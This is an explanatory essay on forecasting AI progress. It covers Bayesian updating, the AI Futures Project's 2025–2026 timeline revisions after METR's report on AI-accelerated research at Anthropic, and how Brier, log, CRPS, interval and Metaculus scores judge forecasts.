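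In July, a company reports that an unreleased model does very well on benchmark B. She thinks there is a 60% chance of such a report if a public model will pass by December, and a 20% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 0.29 to 0.87 and her forecast from about 23% to about 47%.

The ratio depends on how likely the evidence would be under failure as well as under success, which is easy to forget. If the company publishes a positive report every summer whatever its models can do, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should stay about the same. Counting the same evidence more than once is a similar mistake. If five newspapers carry the company's report and she multiplies her odds by 3 for each one, her forecast rises to nearly 99% even though all five articles repeat a single press release.

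Bayes' rule also shows why an average of several forecasts can be too close to 50%. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each learns a different fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 75%. The median, the mean and the log-odds average are all 75%. But someone who knew both facts, and had reason to think them independent, would multiply the odds by 9 and say 90%.

### Why a forecast should not drift predictably

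If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance today but is sure she will give it 60% next month, she must already have grounds for 60% and should say 60% now. More generally, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one.

The fall from 40% to 23% in the example doesn't break this rule. In January she gave a 22.5% chance of success in the first half of the year, which would have raised her forecast to 100%, and a 77.5% chance of no success, which would lower it to 22.5%. The average is 0.225 × 100% + 0.775 × 22.5%, or about 40%, which matches her January forecast. Her forecast was likely to fall, but the small chance of a big rise meant that she didn't expect it to fall on average.

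The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test on this rule in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They square every change in a forecast, including the last jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, and add up the squares. For a forecaster who revises correctly, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is her first probability. For benchmark B, that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24.

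To prove this, let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. Since q equals p on average, the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p², which equals p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q). p(1 − p) measures uncertainty because it is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. So on average each squared movement equals the uncertainty it removes, and the movements have removed all of it once the answer is known.

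The benchmark B forecast could have gone five ways:

| What happens | Chance | Forecast | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model succeeds by June | 22.5% | 40 → 100 | 0.36 |
| Report in July, then success | 10.5% | 40 → 23 → 47 → 100 | 0.37 |
| Report in July, then failure | 12% | 40 → 23 → 47 → 0 | 0.31 |
| No report, then success | 7% | 40 → 23 → 13 → 100 | 0.80 |
| No report, then failure | 48% | 40 → 23 → 13 → 0 | 0.06 |

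Weighted by their probabilities, the five sums average 0.24, though none of them is close to 0.24. It therefore takes many questions to test whether a forecaster revises well, and one question is almost no evidence. If her sums average well above p(1 − p), she is revising more than her evidence justifies, and if they average well below it, she may be reacting too slowly. A forecaster who moves from 40% to 100% in twelve steps of five points has a sum of only 0.03. That can happen once to a good forecaster, but if it keeps happening, she is taking weeks to absorb news that she should have absorbed at once.

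Forecasters seem to benefit from revising often and in small steps. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) examined more than 400,000 forecasts on nearly 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the less accurate ones tended to confirm their first number or to change it rarely and by a lot. This doesn't prove that smaller steps improve accuracy, since a person whose first forecast is good has less to correct. World politics may also produce fewer sudden jumps than AI does.

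### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Few groups have published their revisions as fully as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasts concern several milestones, and much confusion comes from comparing the date of one with the date of another:

- An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
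- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

These are the main changes in the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

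| Period or date of revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026 | AGI | 2028 → end of 2030 | 2031 → start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 → mid-2028 | early 2032 → mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 → 2027 | about 2030 → 2027 |

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI passing the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. Its authors' own median forecasts were mostly later than these dates from the start, and they moved later still during 2025.

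In December 2025 the group released a new model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The authors' personal medians moved by less. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now around 2030.

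Three months later the dates moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In it, Kokotajlo (2026) gave four reasons for the earlier Automated Coder dates:

- The group had switched to METR's new version of its time-horizon measurements.
- It had added data for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
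- Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5.
- Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

The first three overlap, because the new measurements and the new models explain much of the faster doubling time. The fourth is a judgement about what the milestone requires. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. So more than a third of Kokotajlo's shift of roughly a year and a half could have come from lowering that requirement. The group's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

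By August the group had become less happy with time horizons as a guide. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It added two other methods and preferred the one that tracks how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, this method estimates how long u − 1 takes to double and extends that trend. The dates became only slightly earlier, and the group said it felt somewhat more confident in them, but less than three months later it changed them drastically.

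### The METR report of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They saw training data, staff surveys and test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites a measurement that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration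 to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

The choice of data also affected this trend. The report's figure rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with a model called Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like an acceleration.

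In informal polls, employees gave far higher estimates, guessing that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Critics quoted or described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that too much was missing and that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. A reader who can't see the evidence has to update on METR's opinion of it, and should use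 a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than METR's researchers would.

Five days after the METR report appeared, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their forecast of a SAR in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They called the report the largest single influence on their forecast. They also calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, less than a year after Kokotajlo had said that events were running behind it.

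Their figure of 1.7 for that contribution follows from METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. At the low end of METR's range, 80% of an extra 0.3 is 0.24, which gives a speed-up of only 1.24.

Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 at just under 4%. To get from 4% to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24. METR's estimate is probably not that strong by itself, because METR thought a much smaller acceleration could explain the same data. But the 4% was conditional on the model being sound. Suppose a forecaster had allowed a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of the speed-up if it was. Her probability in August would have been 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 9%, and a likelihood ratio of 10 would have taken her to even odds. People who publish a model's output can easily forget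 this allowance.

One of the two ways the group revised its dates was to extend several simple trends, which put the SAR between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One trend followed the AIs' "research taste", or skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, and another followed the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. The trends' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them draw on Anthropic's figures for the same few months and will all be wrong if those months were unusual.

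The group also filtered the many possible paths for AI progress that its model generates, keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. This applies Bayes' rule by elimination. Among paths with a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date for the SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because the paths that met both conditions had been growing more slowly. Filtering this way treats 1.7 as exact, so the results are more precise than METR's evidence allows.

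### Whether the revision came too late

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but, in his response to the new dates, told people they should have made many of these revisions months earlier. He asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. His criticism applies the rule against predictable drift, since anyone who expected METR to find a large acceleration should have revised their forecast before it did.

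There had been signs. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to Anthropic's claim that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He inferred that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good as before. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before the METR report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

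These signs were weaker than they look in hindsight. Kwa stressed that others at METR disagreed with him, and his result concerns researchers' output. Lifland and colleagues point out that making staff 1.7 times as productive speeds up overall progress by much less than that. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't create more of it. Mowshowitz himself mentions that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Some of the best evidence was also private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, but METR didn't publish that until November.

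Mowshowitz goes further and argues that a major revision now shows an earlier mistake. That doesn't follow, because events correctly given a 4% chance sometimes happen. His argument is stronger for the weeks after August, when Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5 should have raised the probability of 1.7 well above 4%. But the group publishes its dates only every few months, so it may well have revised them privately in those weeks.

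The direction of the revisions proves little either. The group moved its dates earlier in April, August and November of 2026, but it had moved them later during 2025. Even if each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three moves in 2026 would have gone the same way a quarter of the time. No one can yet apply Augenblick and Rabin's test, because it needs a series of probabilities for one fixed event and then the outcome, and the group has mostly announced medians for different milestones. Its revisions would be much easier to judge if it regularly published a probability for one event, such as "a SAR by the end of 2028".

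### Evidence that real work is progressing more slowly

Other new data point towards later dates. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. The corresponding estimates from benchmark scores are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

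METR had expected some gap, because its task lengths are the times a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular code might be up to ten times faster. A good part of the gap remains unexplained, and Naam attributes it to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

If real-work horizons also doubled every four months, they would make up a factor of 33 in about 20 months, so the gap would delay the forecasts without overturning them. Naam's more important claim is that these horizons are growing more slowly than that. He reports that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

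Four months is a short period, and OpenAI changed its method when it released the longer series in November. People also tend to use better tools for harder jobs. If researchers gave the newer models vaguer and more difficult tasks of the same length, the success rate could stay flat while the models improved. Even so, a SAR would have to do messy work as well as tidy work, so these figures are more relevant to that milestone than another benchmark score would be.

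Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a lot of it. METR excluded only one such input with confidence, the growth of training compute. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not settle how much AI contributed.

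METR and Naam could both be right, since METR measured well-specified tasks at Anthropic and Naam's figures cover everyday work at OpenAI and Google. A forecaster still has to decide how far Naam's figures should change her forecast. Suppose she gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and thinks growth as slow as Naam describes is half as likely if a SAR is coming then as if one isn't. Her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which lowers her forecast to 43%. Comparable figures from Anthropic would help her more, but as Naam complains, the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

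## Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Suppose a public model passes 80% on benchmark B in the last days of December, so the judge settles the question as Yes. The forecaster had put the probability of Yes at 40% in January and 47% at the end of July. The later forecast gave more probability to what happened, and a scoring rule quantifies that difference.

Most forecasting projects use one of two rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

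Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave Yes a probability of p, the log score is ln p after a Yes and ln(1 − p) after a No. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

| Forecast | Brier, if a model passes | Brier, if none does | Log, if a model passes | Log, if none does |
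|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (January) | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| 47% (July) | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Both of her forecasts scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have. This is weak evidence about her skill as a forecaster, because any forecast below 50% scores worse than 50% when the event happens.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those in the table. Some forecasting studies still use this scale, so scores from two sources can be compared directly only if both use the same one.

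### Which day's forecast counts

Suppose the forecaster kept her forecast at 40% through June, lowered it to 23% for July and raised it to 47% from August through December. One way to score her is to average the scores of her forecasts, weighting each by how long she held the forecast. Her Brier score is then (6 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.59 + 5 × 0.28)/12, or 0.35, and her log score is −0.90.

A rival who makes her first forecast in August, also at 47%, would score 0.28 over the days she took part. She looks better only because she skipped the months when everyone knew less. Organisers can avoid this by scoring the forecasts everybody held on the same day, which Metaculus calls a spot score. Metaculus normally averages over time instead, because it wants people to keep their forecasts current. On its scale, zero means no better than a simple comparison forecast, and people get a zero for the time before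 they join.

Questions that can end early need another scoring rule. The question about benchmark B resolves Yes as soon as a model passes, but it can't resolve No until 31 December. In the previous section, the forecaster gave a 22.5% chance to success in the first half of the year, 17.5% to success in the second half and 60% to no success. Suppose that any first-half success would come at the end of June, and that the organisers average her scores only up to the day the question resolves. If a model passes in June, her first-half forecast determines her whole score. Otherwise it determines half. The Yes outcomes therefore have a total weight of 0.225 + 0.175/2 = 0.3125, and the No outcome has a weight of 0.6/2 = 0.3. She gets the best expected score by forecasting 0.3125/0.6125, or 51%, in the first half, although she believes the probability is 40%.

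Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the remedy, which is to score the days remaining after an early answer as zero and still count them in the average. Every day then has the same weight whatever happens, and she does best by saying 40%. The drawback is that people who were right early can be puzzled by how small their scores are.

### Why honest forecasts should score best

Brier worried that weather forecasters would tailor their forecasts to the scoring system instead of reporting what they believed. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and wanted a score that would give them no reason to do it. Statisticians now call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

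The Brier score is strictly proper. If she believes p and reports q, she expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p.

The formula also shows that misreporting worsens her expected score by the square of the difference between the probability she states, q, and the one she believes, p. Reporting q = p also maximizes her expected log score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

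The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects an error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she reports 60%, but only 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 if she reports 100%. Lower is better, so she can improve her expected score by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would raise her expected score from 0.24 to 0.40.

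Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tested how far an improper rule can mislead forecasters. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five computer simulations of the weather two days ahead. The simulations were too similar to one another, since the typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread, so a good forecast needed a wider spread. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors to find which gave the best average score. Under four proper rules, the best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4. Under two improper rules, which score a forecast by the probability it gives to values at or near the observed one, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02. Anyone who tuned a forecasting system by those two rules would have been almost certain of values that were typically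 off by more than 3 millibars.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score. Suppose five people all believe an event has a 60% chance, and the best score wins the only prize. If all five say 60%, each can expect a fifth of the prize. If one says 95% instead, she has a 60% chance of winning outright, because she wins whenever the event happens. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* raises the same problem with rankings that count top-ten finishes, since overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score in the long run but can amplify good luck in the short run. Metaculus pays tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and describes this as essentially proper when there are enough independent questions.

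### Rare events

The two rules differ most when something happens that forecasters thought unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 2% and another gives it 9%:

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it happens | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| 9% | 0.83 | 0.0081 | −2.41 | −0.09 |

Both forecasters had very bad Brier scores, though the second's was slightly better. Their log scores differ by 1.50, the natural logarithm of 4.5, which is the ratio of 9% to 2%. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to have the better model of the world should now favour the second by 4.5 to 1. The log score also separates small probabilities that the Brier score barely distinguishes. If an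 event happens, forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million get Brier scores of 0.998 and 0.999998, but log scores of −6.9 and −13.8.

Metaculus prefers the log score because one of its main aims is to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The log score is also closely related to how fast a bettor's money grows.

Under the log score, one question can outweigh all the others. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise her average. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within those limits, one mistake by the judge can put a forecaster who always says 99% ahead of one who always says 99.9%. If a hundred events all happen but the judge marks one as a No, their average log scores are −0.056 and −0.070 respectively. Their Brier scores are nearly equal,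 at 0.0099 and 0.0100.

Scoring rules can be compared by what a forecast's errors would cost someone who acted on it. A person who can pay c for a precaution that prevents a loss of 1 should take it if the probability of the loss is above c. A poor forecast leads her to pay for precautions she didn't need or skip ones she did. If c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average cost of her mistakes is half the Brier score. The same calculation gives the log score if values of c near 0 and 1 get much more weight. Gneiting and Raftery take this way of comparing rules from the statistician Mark Schervish.

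The log score suits decisions about modest precautions against large losses, where the difference between a probability of 0.1% and one of 1% can change the decision. Much of the argument about catastrophic risk from AI concerns such decisions. The Brier score seems safer for a large set of ordinary questions, especially if some outcomes may be judged incorrectly.

### Calibration and discrimination

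An average score doesn't show what a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. The calculation starts by sorting N forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k has n_k forecasts at probability P_k, and the events they forecast happened with frequency f_k. Across all N forecasts, the events happened with frequency f.

- The calibration error is the average of (f_k − P_k)², weighted by the size of each group.
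- Discrimination is the average of (f_k − f)², with the same weights.
- Base uncertainty is f(1 − f).

Brier score = base uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance and four of them happen, then gives five others a 20% chance and one happens. The stated probabilities match the frequencies, so the calibration error is 0. Half of all the events happened, so base uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The frequency in each group differs from the overall frequency by 0.3, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16.

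Someone who said 50% all ten times would also be perfectly calibrated, since half the events happened. But she wouldn't have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, so her discrimination would be zero and her score would be 0.25. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores (2008)* notes that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. A claim that a forecaster is "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete without a measure of discrimination.

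If the first forecaster had sorted the events in the same way but said 95% and 5%, her discrimination would still be 0.09, but her calibration error would be 0.15² = 0.0225 and her score about 0.18. A reader who knows her habits can fairly easily correct this by replacing every 95% with 80%. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can fix calibration after the fact but can't add discrimination. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* bases the whole split on this kind of correction. It defines calibration error as how much the score would improve if each probability were replaced by the observed frequency for its group, and discrimination as how much better those corrected forecasts would score than always stating the overall frequency.

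Base uncertainty depends on the questions. If 10% of the events in a set happen, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. The same score would be excellent on the ten questions above.

### How to read a calibration chart

A calibration chart has the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. Each group of forecasts is a dot, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's dots lie on the diagonal. Brier published an early table of this kind, for 85 rain forecasts:

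| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

On a chart, nearly all of these dots would fall well below the diagonal, so the probabilities the forecasters gave for rain were too high. It rained half the time when they were most confident that it would. But the dots rise steadily from left to right, so the forecasts did separate wet periods from dry ones, and Brier concluded that the forecasters should adjust their scale.

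If a forecaster is overconfident, the dots lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because events she called nearly impossible happen fairly often and events she called nearly certain often fail to happen. A line steeper than the diagonal means she could have given more extreme probabilities. If the line is flat, the events happened equally often whatever probability she gave, so her forecasts carry no information.

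A calibration chart should also show how many forecasts are behind each dot. Brier thought forecasts near 0 or 100% were the most useful, but a chart can look perfect when nearly all the forecasts are near the middle of the range. Dots based on only a few forecasts are also noisy. If five independent events each have an 80% chance, exactly four will happen only 41% of the time, so even a perfect forecaster's dot would usually miss the diagonal.

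The person drawing the chart also has to choose how to group the forecasts. If the groups are very narrow, each may hold a single forecast, so its frequency can only be 0 or 1. The formula then gives the highest possible discrimination, even for someone who guessed at random. Wide groups mix different probabilities, and Siegert shows that the three parts may then not add up exactly to the Brier score.

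### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

The forecaster could also have predicted the best score on benchmark B at the end of the year, rather than whether it would reach 80%. Suppose she had spread her probability evenly from 65% to 90%, which still implies a 40% chance of at least 80%. The best score turns out to be 82%.

Her spread contains a yes/no forecast for every possible threshold: a 20% chance that the score will be 70% or lower, a 40% chance that it will be 75% or lower, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores of all these forecasts. If F(y) is the probability she gave to a result of y or less, and x is the result, then

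CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 for thresholds at or above the result and 0 for those below it. The answer is in the units of the quantity, and lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation (2025)* credits the rule to Matheson and Winkler, who published it in 1976.

Her spread has a CRPS of 2.9 points. A colleague who forecast only the middle of her range, 77.5%, would score 4.5, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Another colleague who spread his probability evenly between 70% and 75% would score 8.7. Being honest about her uncertainty improves her score, but a spread much wider than she needed would have worsened it.

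The log score works for quantities too, using the height of the probability curve at the result instead of a probability. It gives no credit for near misses. If the result fell just outside the range from 83% to 84%, someone who had put all their probability in that range would score minus infinity, the same as someone who had put it all between 20% and 21%. The CRPS would give the first forecaster a much better score. Metaculus also uses the log score for quantities, and prevents infinite penalties by adding a small, uniform amount of probability to everyone's curve.

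The choice of scoring rule can change how two forecasts compare. Metaculus scored two versions of its crowd forecast on AI questions with numerical answers. One was the plain median, and the other gave more weight to people with good records and then made the result more confident. The two were roughly level on the CRPS, but the plain median did better on the log score. Metaculus attributed this mainly to overconfidence, for which the log score has no maximum penalty.

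### Ranges that are too narrow

Counting how many of a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the answer is not enough to judge them, because a forecaster can reach exactly 90% by giving nine ranges that are far too wide and one that is far too narrow.

The interval score also takes the width into account. For a 90% range from l to u it is

- u − l, if the result falls inside;
- u − l plus 20 times the distance by which the result misses, if it falls outside.

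A lower score is better. The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster leaves outside the range, so it is 20 for a 90% range and 4 for a 50% range. This multiplier makes the score proper. If a forecaster giving a 90% range raises her upper limit by one point, she adds 1 to her score whatever the result, but takes off 20 if the result lies above the range. The two balance when the chance of that is 1 in 20, so she does best to put 5% of her probability above the range and, by the same reasoning, 5% below it.

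If the result on benchmark B were 82%, a range of 60% to 90% would score 30, and a range of 70% to 80% would score 10 + 20 × 2 = 50. If the result were 79%, the narrower range would score only 10.

Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges for a simulated process whose volatility kept changing. Over 100,000 forecasts, each method's ranges contained the result about 95% of the time. One method had the narrowest ranges on average, 3.79 units against 4.00 for the standard method, but a worse interval score, 10.64 against 9.55. It kept its average width down by giving very narrow ranges when the process was most volatile. Someone comparing the methods only on hit rate and average width would have chosen it over the standard method.

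Forecast ranges can look too narrow even before the outcome is known. In a survey about AI in 2027 and 2030, Carlini asked respondents for a 90% range for the share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a well-known programming contest. A range of 0 to 100% would have been certain to contain the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no answer could lie inside more than half of them.

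One question on which at most half of the 90% ranges can contain the answer would prove little, because people who share the same information can all miss together. If their ranges were sound, an average of 90% would contain the answer across many questions, so that question would be offset by others on which nearly everyone was right. But Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

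No one seems to have publicly graded these answers. Carlini wrote in February 2025 that it was too early to do so, and he had promised to email respondents every year, starting in January 2026, about how their forecasts were holding up. He also thought that OpenAI's model o3 had probably beaten more than 90% of contestants by February 2025. If so, any range that ended below 90% was already wrong, because a best-ever result can't fall.

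Experts have done better with ranges, at least as a group. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at Katja Grace's 2016 survey, in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. By the time of the article, the only milestone that had fallen outside the experts' 90% range was beating people at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done. That is impressive, but it measures only whether outcomes fell within the ranges, which may have been very wide. An interval score would also penalize the ranges for their width.

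### Dates that have not arrived

A forecast of when an event will happen is hard to score before the event happens. Part of it can still be scored, because a probability distribution over dates gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date, and some of those dates have passed.

The forecast in the first section gave an invented milestone a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, those two probabilities have Brier scores of 0.0025 and 0.0625. A forecaster who gave it a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 would score 0.36 for that date. Someone who was certain it would never arrive would score a perfect 0 for both dates.

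This partial score is proper if the organisers fix the dates in advance, but sceptics will lead until the event occurs. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the person who said "never" will score 1 for the end of 2028 and every later date. The first forecaster gave 40% by the end of 2028 and 52% by the end of 2029, so she will score 0.36 and 0.23. Organisers can change who wins by stopping the scoring just before or just after such an event.

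A forecast that gives only a median date can't be usefully scored with the Brier score, because the 50% chance it gives the event of happening by that date scores 0.25 whether or not it does. An organiser can instead use the absolute error, which is the number of years by which the median missed, but only once the event has happened. Absolute error is a proper score for a median, though not for a probability.

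On most forecasting sites, a question about when an event will happen has a last date. If the event happens after that date, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecaster gave to dates after the last one. Two people who gave 30% to those later dates get the same score, even if one had the following year in mind and the other the next century.

### Scores compared with other people's

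All these scores depend on how hard the questions were. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a person's average Brier score can depend on which events they choose to forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that even a 100% hit rate would be unimpressive on questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and concludes that forecasters can only be measured against one another.

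One remedy is to compare a forecaster with a simple rule on the same questions. A skill score measures how much of the gap between the rule's score and a perfect score she closed. In the ten-question example, she scored 0.16 and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so her skill score is (0.25 − 0.16)/0.25, or 36%. Skill scores of this kind are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score, but Murphy showed that for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts.

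A forecast's measured advantage depends heavily on the rule it is compared with. Siegert scored forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, which had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees. A rule that gave the distribution of temperatures across all the years as its forecast for every summer scored 0.215, so the forecasts seemed better by 0.077. But European summers were getting warmer, and a rule that predicted each summer from the one before scored 0.179. Against that rule, the advantage shrank by nearly half, to 0.041. AI benchmark scores have an even clearer trend, so a forecaster may beat a "no change" rule on them just by predicting that scores will rise.

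Metaculus publishes two relative scores, both built on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an equal chance for every outcome. Metaculus takes the difference between the two log scores and rescales it so that a perfect forecast earns 100. For a yes/no question this comes to 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5)/ln 2, where p is the probability given to what happened. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. These are the scores for the five people from the previous section who forecast benchmark B:

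| Forecast | Baseline, if a model passes | Baseline, if none does | Peer, if a model passes | Peer, if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −232 | +85 | −157 | +141 |
| 30% | −74 | +49 | −20 | +110 |
| 40% | −32 | +26 | +16 | +91 |
| 45% | −15 | +14 | +31 | +80 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | +130 | −421 |

When a model passes, the person who said 40% gets a Baseline score of −32, because she did worse than a forecast of 50% would have, and a Peer score of +16, because she did better than the average of the other forecasters. The Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, apart from rounding, so they measure only how people did relative to each other. A Peer score of +16 is therefore more impressive against professionals than against beginners. The Baseline score doesn't depend on the other forecasters, but a high one is easy to earn on questions where 50% is clearly a bad forecast.

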